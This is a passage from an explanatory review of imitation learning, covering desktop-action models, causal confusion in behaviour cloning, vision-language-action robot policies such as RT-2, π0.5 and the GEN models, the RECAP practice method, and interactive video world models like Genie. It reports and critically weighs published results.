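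Desktop actions can be harder to infer than game actions because their effects may appear much later. Copying text changes nothing on the screen, so only a later paste shows that the user copied it. The inverse dynamics model therefore processes a whole stretch of video with every action blanked out. It first fills in the actions it predicts with the highest confidence, then uses those to infer the rest.

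FDM-1 predicts the user's next action from earlier frames and actions, so it is a policy, although FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which normally means a world model. Each key press, key release and scroll is a token. Standard Intelligence splits mouse movements into horizontal and vertical parts and sorts each into one of 49 bins, which are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. The model also predicts where the next click will land. It can fit about an hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, whereas VPT, according to the company, had six seconds of context.

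The company tested models on six kinds of task, with 5,000 attempts per task at each stage of training. Models trained on inferred labels did better than those trained on contractors' recordings at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and manipulating interfaces. They improved more slowly at typing and verbal tasks, which the company attributes to errors in the inferred labels. The videos with inferred labels were also different and far more varied, so these tests don't isolate the effect of the labelling method.

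For the driving test, the company fine-tuned FDM-1 on less than an hour of driving data. The model then steered a real car through turns around a San Francisco block by pressing arrow keys in a web interface. FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy in predicting whether a driver would press left, right or nothing, well above a version that had only the pretrained video encoder. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but always answering "nothing" could do better, because roads are mostly straight.

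The announcement includes demonstrations and the company's own evaluations, but no standard benchmark results. In one demonstration, FDM-1 makes a gear in the design program Blender. The company recorded this demonstration on a virtual machine that can save its state and branch into many copies, so the clip alone doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. The announcement is better evidence that developers can label desktop video on this scale than that FDM-1 can finish an office task.

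Standard Intelligence did not start FDM-1 from a language model, but its training data included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts. The model therefore did learn from language, so it is not a clean test of Karpathy's view. Other developers begin with a language model and use far less video. The game-playing policy in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) started from the pretrained Qwen3.5-4B and learned by cloning alone from 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations. Its developers point out that comparing hours of play across such projects gives only a rough idea of scale.

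### Copying a symptom of the action

A policy can predict recorded actions very well by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings, the light and the braking almost always go together, so a policy trained to imitate the driver can learn to brake when the light is on. When that policy drives the car, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake.

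Unlike self-delusion, causal confusion can occur even when nothing is hidden from the policy. The policy may rely on the light even when its input shows a pedestrian in the road.

The most common misleading cue is the policy's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. Suppose a player changes keys every two seconds and the software records 20 frames per second. Repeating the previous key is then correct on 39 frames out of 40, so a policy that does only this is 97.5% accurate on recordings but never changes keys in a game.

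de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the input in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Cloned policies then needed many more demonstrations to play equally well, or never managed it. In Pong, the extra information lowered the loss on held-out recordings while making the policy play worse. They also reproduce results from a driving study in the game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared policies with and without a record of the car's past positions:

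| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Driving distance (higher is better) | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted the recordings better was much worse at driving.

To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its input features. They then tried different subsets in the environment and used the total reward to find the features that had caused the expert's actions. In a hopping simulation, this took tens of episodes. Alternatively, they could ask the expert what to do in selected situations, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. Both methods needed information that was not in the recordings.

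### Whether scale reduces the confusion

The cloning loss does penalize a network somewhat for relying only on the misleading cue. In the example with the two-second key changes, suppose there are only two keys. The best possible copycat gives the previous key a probability of 0.975, for an average loss of 0.12 per frame. About four-fifths of that loss comes from the one frame in 40 where the player switches. A network that predicts switches from the picture will have a lower loss, but it has to learn this from a small fraction of the frames. Larger networks and more data might therefore help.

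Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested this idea. They began with a toy version of the braking problem. The input says whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on, along with three random numbers. Obstacles last for several frames, so the light usually goes with braking. The researchers measured

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

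which is large if the network responds to the obstacle and ignores the light. Networks with more layers learned the right rule faster. A network with a single linear layer made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the problem.

The main experiment used Pixels2Play, a policy for 3D games from an earlier paper, *Pixels to Play* (2025). Yue and colleagues collected more than 8,300 hours of skilled human play in over 40 games, along with the real key presses and mouse movements. Less than 1% of the data came from a procedure like DAgger, in which a person took over when the policy got stuck. The policy reads small images and its own past actions 20 times per second. Including the past actions allows the policy to copy them, but the researchers found that it also made the play more human-like, because the policy learned to hold keys down for several frames.

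They trained four sizes of model on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours. For the largest model, the test loss followed

L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames. Each doubling of the data therefore removes about 15% of the loss above the floor of 1.111.

To measure copying, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the past actions unchanged. A model that was copying its past actions would make nearly the same predictions, so a larger change in predictions gives a higher "causality score". The score generally rose with the size of the model and the dataset, except when there was very little data.

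This supports the title's claim only in part. The score measures how much the model uses the picture, and a model that reacts to irrelevant scenery would also score well. It kept rising even when models had begun to overfit. The experiment also doesn't separate size from depth:

| Parameters | Layers | Hovercraft lap (seconds) | Shooting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
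| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

The last two columns show results from closed-loop tests in simple games that the researchers built. The shooting score is hits made minus hits taken. Lap times correlate more closely with the number of layers than with the number of parameters, though each figure is the average of only three runs.

The researchers themselves also judged clips from Doom, Quake and two Roblox games, without knowing which model had produced each one, and preferred the 1.2-billion-parameter model. Yue and colleagues describe its play as competitive with human players'. But the judges compared the models only with each other, so their votes don't test that claim.

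One part of Quake shows a limit of cloning that better prediction may not remove. The player has to press three red buttons in a maze to open a door. The models consistently failed to press all three until Yue and colleagues added the instruction "press the red button", which substantially raised the success rate. They explain that walking past a button differs only slightly from the expert's behaviour. In the cloning loss, the mistake amounts to a few wrong frames, but it keeps the door shut.

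Another of their experiments suggests that VPT's recipe doesn't always help. They used an inverse dynamics model to label web video, about ten times as much as they had of human recordings, and pretrained a 600-million-parameter model on that video. The test loss fell substantially, but the judges did not significantly prefer the pretrained model's play. In the simple games, the model's lap time improved from 44 to 38 seconds, but its shooting score fell from 28 to 24. The researchers suspect that video of unrelated games introduced odd movements. Baker and colleagues had also found that loss was a poor guide to how well their models played.

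Even tiny differences between recordings and live play can matter. Early versions of Pixels2Play did well on recordings but badly in live games, partly because the training videos were compressed and the live frames were not. The training and playing programs also used different functions to shrink images, which affected the policy even though people could not see the difference.

### From desktop games to robots

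Choi and colleagues tested whether recorded play can help with physical tasks. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games in one month. An inverse dynamics model trained on this kind of data then labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube video. Its labels were less reliable for games it had not seen. Its keyboard accuracy was 28% on *Ogu and the Secret Forest*. For *Battlefield 6*, the paper's results table gives 48%, but its text gives 63%.

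The researchers started with InternVL3-1B, a network with a billion parameters that had already learned from images and text. They trained one copy on 259 hours of the human play and another on the human play plus the YouTube video, and left a third without any desktop training. All three then learned robot tasks from demonstrations. The table gives their success rates in percent:

| Test | No desktop play | Human play | Human play and YouTube |
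|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated arm) | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| Meta-World (simulated arm) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| Picking up a cube with a real arm | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |

The paper's abstract presents 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS as one model's results, but they come from two different models. Adding the YouTube video made the network better at navigation and worse at LIBERO. Choi and colleagues think handling objects needs precise human labels, while navigation gains more from variety. The result with the real arm is weak evidence, because the 70% and 80% success rates are 21 and 24 successes out of 30 attempts.

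The largest gain, almost 40 points on LIBERO's long tasks, came from adding recorded actions to a network that already had language pretraining. The data explanation predicts this gain, but it is also compatible with Karpathy's view, because every version that learned from play had learned from language first. No network in the comparison received the same amount of extra training on something other than play, so some of the gain may have come from more training on images rather than from the recorded actions.

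## Robots trained on human demonstrations

Developers have built large robot policies both with and without pretraining on language. Google DeepMind and the company Physical Intelligence start with a network trained on web text and images, then train it on robot demonstrations. Generalist AI trains its models from scratch on recordings of physical work.

Robot demonstrations usually come from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot's arms remotely while software records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Robots should be a hard case for cloning because tests on a working robot are closed-loop and errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially.

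### From a camera image to a motor command

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) reads camera images and an instruction, and usually the positions of the robot's joints. It then predicts the next action or a short chunk of actions. Training maximises the sum over the demonstrations of

log π(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ)

where o_t stands for the images and joint readings, ℓ for the instruction and a_{t:t+H} for the chunk of actions that the demonstrator took. This is behaviour cloning with an instruction. The systems differ mainly in how they represent the actions.

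*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) writes each robot action as text consisting of eight whole numbers. The first tells the robot whether to stop, the next six give the change in the position and rotation of its hand, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. The researchers divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, so an action might read "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". They took networks that answer questions about pictures and used ordinary next-token prediction to train them to answer with these numbers when asked which action the robot should take.

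Writing out every number works for slow movements. RT-2's largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three actions per second. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 sends its robots 50 commands per second, each with 18 or 19 numbers, so one second of movement contains at least 900 numbers. A tokeniser called FAST compresses these numbers into fewer tokens, but the network must still produce the tokens one at a time. According to Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), a robot using FAST tokens took twice as long to clear a table as one that generated continuous actions.

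The π series generates continuous actions by *flow matching*, a form of denoising. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, mix a recorded chunk of actions a with random noise ω:

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network sees the mixture, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict ω − a. Suppose the recorded command for one joint is 0.6, the noise is −0.2 and τ is 0.5. The network receives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.2 and should output −0.8. To act, the program starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in ten small steps.

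Different noise can lead to different actions. This matters if half the demonstrators reached around an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network that predicted the action directly and minimised the squared error would learn the average of the two paths, and the robot would hit the obstacle.

The full training loss for π0.5 is

L = −log p(tokens | o, ℓ) + α‖ω − a − f(a_τ, o, ℓ)‖²

where f is the network's prediction of ω − a. In the first stage of training α is 0, so π0.5 learns entirely by next-token prediction, on words, object locations and FAST action tokens. In the second stage α is 10, and a smaller added network, the *action expert*, learns to produce continuous actions. In use, π0.5 first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates one second of movement to carry it out.

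RT-2 and π0.5 are policies rather than world models, because they don't predict the next image. Neither receives a reward, although Black and colleagues kept only successful and reasonably short episodes of household data for the second stage of π0.5's training.

### What web text and images add

Brohan and colleagues trained versions of RT-2 with and without web pretraining and tested them with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms:

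| Parameters | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Robot data only, from scratch | 9% |
| 5 billion | Web pretraining, then robot data | 42% |
| 5 billion | Web pretraining, then robot and web data together | 44% |
| 55 billion | Web pretraining, then robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion | Web pretraining, then robot and web data together | 63% |

Web pretraining probably adds less than the 33-point difference between the first two rows, because five billion parameters is a lot for a dataset that 13 robots collected in an office kitchen. RT-1, an earlier model with 35 million parameters and no vision-language pretraining, averaged 32% in these tests. On the kinds of task that the demonstrations covered, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time and RT-2 at most 93%.

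Web pretraining helped most when the instruction required knowledge that was missing from the robot data. For example, the researchers told the robot to move a banana near the sum of two plus one, or an apple to a cup of the same colour. On a set of such tasks, the best version of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. But RT-2 did not learn new movements from the web. It did poorly at folding a towel or wiping with one, and when it pushed a pen, the pen rolled off the table.

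Black and colleagues tested the contribution of each kind of data to π0.5 by leaving it out. Only about 400 hours of the training data showed mobile robots doing housework, and 97.6% of the examples in the first stage came from other sources. In one test, the robot had to put named objects away in a kitchen it had not seen. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives these success rates:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
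|---|---|---|
| All of it | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from various robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns involve different objects, so the useful comparison is within each column. Removing either source of robot data hurt performance in both columns, and by more than removing web data, which hurt only with unfamiliar objects. Removing web data had no statistically significant effect on longer jobs, such as putting the dishes in the sink or making a bed.

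These figures understate what the web contributed. Every version of π0.5 started from a network trained on web text and images, so the "no web data" row measures only the benefit of further training on such data. That benefit exists partly because robot training can damage what the network learned earlier. When Physical Intelligence added an action expert to a pretrained network in the simplest way, the robot became worse at following instructions. Told to put a spoon in a container, it picked up a piece of trash. Physical Intelligence now prevents the action expert's errors from changing the rest of the network, which learns about movement from FAST tokens instead.

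Another experiment varied how the system chose each subtask but kept the part that moves the robot the same. Web data helped significantly. But GPT-4, which received a description of the task and a list of common subtasks, did worse than every version of π0.5. The full π0.5 model did better than a human expert who chose the subtasks. Part of its skill came from a small set of recordings in which people talked a robot through a job, one command at a time. These made up about 11% of the mobile robots' subtask examples, and leaving them out significantly reduced performance.

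GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of text, but it had no training on records of someone choosing the next step while watching this robot work. This gap fits the data explanation, and a small number of suitable records did a lot to fill it. The comparison is uneven, though, because GPT-4 received only a prompt, while π0.5 had trained on the same kinds of job. A newer language model might also do better.

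The variety of recorded actions mattered as well as the amount. Black and colleagues trained models on housework from 3 to 104 locations, giving each model the same number of distinct examples. Performance in new homes generally improved with more locations. The model trained on all 104 did about as well as one that had also trained in the test homes. The training procedure was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the data.

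The RT-2 and π0.5 results suggest that web data contains a lot about what objects are and which step should come next, but little about how to move. This fits Alaswad and colleagues' claim that writing leaves out distances and forces. The results are weaker evidence about language models in office work, where many actions are themselves text.

### Training from scratch on physical work

Generalist AI has announced a series of robot models that do not start from a web-trained network. All the results below come from the company's own tests.

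Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The researchers pretrained versions on different amounts of this data and then fine-tuned each one by supervised learning on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next action followed a power law:

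L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded action sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling of the data would cut the error by about 7%. Unlike the law that Yue and colleagues fitted to video-game play, this one has no floor. It can't hold indefinitely, because people doing the same job do not all move in the same way, and more data won't remove that variation.

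Network size also mattered. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

The closed-loop tests are more informative than prediction error, because the video-game policies showed that lower error does not always mean better play. In blind comparisons on real robots, GEN-0's average success rate rose with the amount of pretraining data, even when fine-tuning used only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from models trained on all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data. Generalist describes only supervised fine-tuning for these experiments, so they are good evidence that more recorded action can improve a policy without RL.

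In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which had trained on more than half a million hours of recordings. Its pretraining data contains no robot data and comes from people wearing inexpensive sensors as they work. The model therefore has to adapt to the robot and the task at the same time, and each result used about one hour of robot data. The company published these success rates:

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
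|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The averages in the announcement match these three tasks. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach such rates on every task the company has tried, and that some jobs would need higher rates or faster work.

The first two columns both use the GEN-0 design, and pretraining on recorded physical work raised the average by 45 points. The further rise to 99% in the last column is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes. GEN-1 had more data and computing power, but its developers also added RL, new forms of human guidance and new techniques for running the model. They do not say how much each contributed.

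RL also contributed to GEN-1's speed. A robot running GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0. GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrators, which Generalist attributes partly to learning from experience and partly to pretraining on recordings of people working quickly. GEN-1's results are therefore evidence for combining prediction with RL, not for prediction alone.

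### Copying a single demonstration

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports results that depend less on such additions. GEN-1.5 keeps the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings in its context. The researchers placed one 3- to 12-second demonstration of a new task in that context, and the robot then attempted the task without changes to the network's weights. The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet.

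The success rate rose to 66.5% after one training step on a minute of data, and to 83% after ten steps on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations. Because those ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, the company suggests that the model was reorganising skills it already had.

Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to learn from demonstrations in context. Its pretraining data consisted only of randomly chosen, continuous stretches of recorded activity. The company is unsure why the ability appeared but offers two hypotheses. One is that physical observations and actions come in bursts, with a few common patterns and many rare ones, a structure that researchers have linked to in-context learning in language models. The other is that physical work is repetitive. If someone packs one item after another, a model can better predict the next movement from how the person packed the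 last item. Under either hypothesis, the structure of the data would have led the model to learn to use demonstrations without a new training objective.

This ability is weaker than Algorithm Distillation's. GEN-1.5 copies a successful example, while the Algorithm Distillation model improved by using rewards from its own failures and successes. Gato also received a demonstration in its context by default. GEN-1.5 is new in copying a demonstration with a physical robot, on tasks that the company says it did not plan into the training data.

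The 59% lacks an important control, the robot's success rate without a demonstration. A robot facing a single closed jar might try to open it anyway. In other tests in the announcement, models fine-tuned only to put one block into a bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour, so pretraining alone can lead the robot to carry out sensible tasks that nobody has shown it.

### Practice, corrections and rewards

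Physical Intelligence made a more explicit addition to imitation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP, in which a robot improves by practising. It begins with a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned on demonstrations of one task. The method then works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
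2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts and demonstrations to predict how many steps remain before success.
3. The program uses these predictions to decide whether each recorded action was better or worse than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the recorded actions, with each one labelled as good or bad.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number after a failure. The value V of a situation is the predicted total reward from that point on. To score an action, the program looks N steps ahead and calculates its advantage:

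A = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 500 more steps, so V is −500. If 50 steps later it predicts 420 more, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 500 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the shirt slips during those 50 steps and the function predicts 480 more, the advantage is −50 − 480 + 500 = −30.

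The policy then reads the words "Advantage: positive" before any action whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" before the others. Corrections by a human expert always count as positive. The policy minimises

−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

where I is the label and α sets the weight of the second term. (For continuous actions, flow matching stands in for the log-likelihood.) When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label. This resembles return conditioning, but the label describes a short stretch of movement instead of a whole episode, so a good fold can count as good even if the robot later drops the shirt.

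The researchers can repeat the cycle with the improved policy. To keep the policy from drifting, they retrain from the original pretrained model in each round, using all the data collected for the task so far.

### RECAP's results

Amin and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of laundry folding, making espresso, and assembling cardboard boxes. They measured the success rate and the throughput (successful tasks per hour). The baseline was the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, before any practice.

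On the two tasks with the largest gains, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the throughput and cut the failure rate by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Throughput can double even when the success rate is already high, because the robot also works faster. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

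The starting model's pretraining had already included advantage labels from a value function, so it was not trained by imitation alone. Amin and colleagues report that this pretraining gave better results than standard fine-tuning, so a comparison with pure imitation might show an even larger gain. RECAP also beat π0.6, a version pretrained by imitation alone, but that model had not been fine-tuned on the task.

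In two smaller experiments, the robot learned without human corrections. In one, it folded T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50%. In the other, it had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Box assembly improved more slowly. Each round used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections, and throughput fell after the first round before doubling after the second.

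### Changed data or a changed objective

RECAP adds the robot's own attempts and an expert's corrections to the training data. The attempts contain slips, retries and awkward positions that a skilled teleoperator seldom gets into, and the corrections show what to do in those positions, much as in DAgger. The policy still learns by predicting recorded actions. The value function also learns by prediction, using recorded results sorted into 201 bins and the same kind of loss as a next-token predictor.

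But the data includes a judgement about which actions brought success closer, and the program prompts the policy only for actions of that kind. After each round, the policy collects new attempts, and training on them makes it better at succeeding quickly. This makes RECAP a form of RL. Ordinary cloning of the same attempts would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes as well as its successes.

The researchers also used two other methods to train policies on the data from the final T-shirt and shorts experiment. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions but gives the better ones more weight. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) pushes the policy directly towards actions with a higher advantage. Neither did much better than the model had before practice, and both fell far short of RECAP. The policy trained with AWR succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly, and PPO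 was stable only when the researchers limited it to very small changes.

More data from practice was therefore not enough by itself, because how training used the data mattered a great deal. Yet PPO, which follows the reward most directly, did poorly, while RECAP kept the imitation loss and added reward information to the policy's input. The main experiments did not include plain imitation of the same attempts and corrections without advantage labels, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the new recordings and how much from labeling which actions were good.

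RECAP also depends on people to label the results, reset the scene and step in to correct mistakes. Amin and colleagues describe the robot's exploration as largely greedy, since it finds new solutions only through random variation in its actions or human intervention. That is enough to make a demonstrated skill faster and more reliable, but it is much less likely to produce a skill that nobody has shown the robot.

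## Video models that predict what an action will do

RT-2 and π0.5 predict a demonstrator's next action but not what the camera would show afterwards. Interactive video models take an action as input and predict the frames that follow, so Sutton's complaint that imitation doesn't involve predicting what will happen applies much less to them.

### One frame after another

Genie 3 is a world model that Google DeepMind announced in August 2025. A user describes a place in words, and the model generates an opening view of it. The user then presses a key, for instance to walk forward. From the description, the earlier frames and the key press, the model generates the next frame, which joins the history. The user reacts with another key press, and the loop starts again. Each frame is a sample from

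p(o_{t+1} | o_0, a_0, …, o_t, a_t, text)

where o stands for a frame and a for an action. An ordinary video game keeps a list of where every wall and tree stands. Genie 3 has no such list, so a tree that leaves the picture survives only if the network can recover it from earlier frames.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model generates 720p video at 24 frames per second. One minute therefore takes 1,440 predictions in a row, each of more than 900,000 pixels. They note that this is harder than generating a whole clip at once, because inaccuracies accumulate. After an error, the model has to continue from a picture unlike those in its training videos, much as a cloned policy's errors lead it into unfamiliar situations.

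Vincent Sitzmann, whose work is described in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, says that the obvious way of generating video frame by frame soon produces images that look like noise. His group's remedy, Diffusion Forcing, adds a different random amount of noise to each frame of a training clip. This trains the network to continue from earlier frames that are partly wrong, so when it generates video it can treat its own earlier frames as slightly unreliable. Like DAgger, the method trains on a wider range of situations, but it needs no expert. The startup Decart built on it to make Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft that runs without game code.

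Google DeepMind announced a successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* reports the same resolution and frame rate, with the addition of matching sound. Users can also change the weather or add a character by typing while they explore.

Reports disagree on how long these worlds stay consistent. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with visual memory reaching back one minute. But TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, reporting on a later Google talk to game developers, puts the limit at around a minute, after which the scene loses coherence. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* gives Genie 4 two minutes of consistency, double Genie 3's. In *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind promises "a few minutes" of interaction.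 After the public release in November, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) put continuous control at about one minute.

Some of these figures are session limits, while others describe the model's memory or the point at which errors become obvious. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* announced an increase in Genie 3's session limit from 60 seconds to three minutes, so the older model now offers the longer sessions. Three minutes is still much shorter than the ten-minute episodes in which VPT's agents looked for diamonds.

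### Who chooses the action

A world model of this kind predicts the consequences of actions but does not choose between them. Even if it correctly predicts that a step to the left leads into a pit and a step to the right leads to a door, a person, a policy or a planning program still has to compare the two outcomes and pick one.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested a setup in which one system chose actions and another predicted their effects. They gave goals to SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent for 3D worlds, which pursued them by sending navigation commands to Genie 3. Genie 3 received the commands but not the goals. If SIMA reached its target, that was evidence that SIMA could choose suitable commands and that Genie 3 could predict their effects.

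Demonstrations of Genie 4 make it easier to confuse the video model's role with the planner's. In one that Mynavi News describes, a humanoid robot called Apollo appears to play checkers. The language model Gemini 4 Argon divides the task into steps and passes them to Genie 4 as text while the video is in progress, and Genie 4 shows the robot carrying them out. In another arrangement, Gemini 3.8 Flash checks the generated frames to see whether each step has worked and revises the plan. A model trained on language does the planning in both cases, so the robot's apparent grasp of the game is no evidence that Genie 4 learned the game by predicting video.

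A world model's performance is therefore direct evidence of whether prediction teaches a model how a world behaves, but only indirect evidence of whether it teaches a model to act. This distinction is less clear when the video contains people, because the model must also predict their choices. To continue a clip of someone making tea, for example, it has to predict that the person will reach for the kettle. Such a model contains something like a policy for the people on screen, although it outputs pixels rather than muscle movements. Some of the robot systems below make use of this implicit policy.

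### Levine's argument from the cave

Text models have acquired more general abilities than video models, although both are trained to predict. Levine (2025) offers an explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*.

He questions whether the success of next-token prediction shows that the mind learns in a similar way. The inference is tempting because next-token prediction is simple and produces abilities that resemble those of the mind, and physicists accept Hooke's law for a spring because it is simple and predicts well. But if the algorithm could build a mind out of observations, it should work at least as well on video, which is closer than text to what a child observes.

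Levine suggests instead that language models copy abilities people already have. People observe the world, think about it and write down the results, and a network that learns to predict the writing acquires some of the thinking. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A video model trained on footage of a falling cup has no record of anyone working out why the cup fell, so the model would have to discover the reason itself.

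If Levine is right, the choice of data matters a great deal, because similar objectives give very different results on text and video. But text gives the better results, although the data explanation usually treats it as the inferior source. The two positions are compatible if text and video lack different things. Text contains conclusions and arguments but leaves out most of the trial and error, and video shows movement without the reasons for it. On that view, language models should reason well and act badly, and video models should need help to do either.

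However, the comparison is not controlled. Most video models learn by denoising rather than by next-token prediction. Developers have also had commercial reasons to train them for entertainment, and a system that answers in words is much easier to question.

### What video might teach

Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, attribute the gap more to neglect of video than to the data itself. They estimate that YouTube alone holds over ten thousand years of video. Video records things that are hard to put into words, such as the friction on a car's tyres or the hand movements that tie a knot. It can also express many tasks in a single format. A model can answer "how do you fold a paper aeroplane?" with a clip of hands folding one. Robots with different joints and motors can use the same video of the desired result as a plan, and a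 smaller network can then work out each robot's commands. Yang and colleagues therefore expect video generation to do for physical tasks what language modelling has done for digital ones.

As a small demonstration, they trained a transformer on the recordings of contractors playing Minecraft that Baker and colleagues had collected. They turned the frames and actions into an alternating sequence of tokens and used ordinary next-token prediction. This gave them a single network, trained with one loss, that worked as a world model when the sequence ended with an action, by predicting the next frame, and as a policy when it ended with a frame, by predicting the next action.

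Yang and colleagues were arguing for a research programme, and some of their examples show that much work remained. The instruction videos they generated showed plausible hands at work but were too generic to answer the questions fully.

Stronger evidence came in September 2025, a few months after Levine's essay. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, without training it for the task. Asked to move a marker through a five-by-five maze, Veo 3 produced at least one correct video in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. The researchers call this *chain-of-frames* reasoning, after the written chain of thought in a language model, because each frame carries out one small step of the solution. Willison's summary of the paper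 includes its caveat that systems designed for a single task still do better.

This weakens the claim that video prediction yields no reasoning at all, but it does less to show that the reasoning came from video. Wiedemer and colleagues could test Veo 3 only in combination with a language model that rewrites the prompt first. They found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the main tasks from the picture, so it is unlikely that the rewriter solved them by itself. Allowing ten attempts per maze is also a generous standard for an agent that has to act on its first attempt.

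There is another possible reason for video's slow start, and it concerns quantity. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up* reports on a study by Meta and New York University that trained single networks from scratch on text, images and video. The researchers measured how to divide a growing computing budget C between a larger network and more data. The best amount of data grew as C^0.53 for language and as C^0.63 for vision. Computing cost is roughly the number of parameters times the amount of data, so the best number of parameters N grows as C^0.47 and C^0.37. The ideal amount of data for a network of a given size is then proportional to

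N^(0.53/0.47) ≈ N^1.13 for language, and N^(0.63/0.37) ≈ N^1.70 for vision.

The ratio of visual data to language data that a network needs grows as N^0.57, where N is its number of parameters. Compared with a network of a billion parameters, one with 100 billion needs about 14 times as much visual data relative to language data, and one with a trillion needs about 51 times as much. Large video models may have fallen behind partly because they had too little data for their size. But the study measured how well networks understood and generated images, not how well they reasoned, so it does not rule out Levine's explanation.

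The same networks learned to predict the effect of a movement. Given an image and a navigation command written as text, they had to generate the next view. Only 1% of the training data had to come from recordings made for this task for the results to be competitive. The networks even responded sensibly to "get out of the shadow!", a kind of command that had never appeared in training. They had learned from general prediction most of what they needed to know about how a view changes as the camera moves. Adding text also improved image generation, and adding plain video did not harm language, which fits the idea that text and video each supply information the other lacks.

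### Balls that obey the training set

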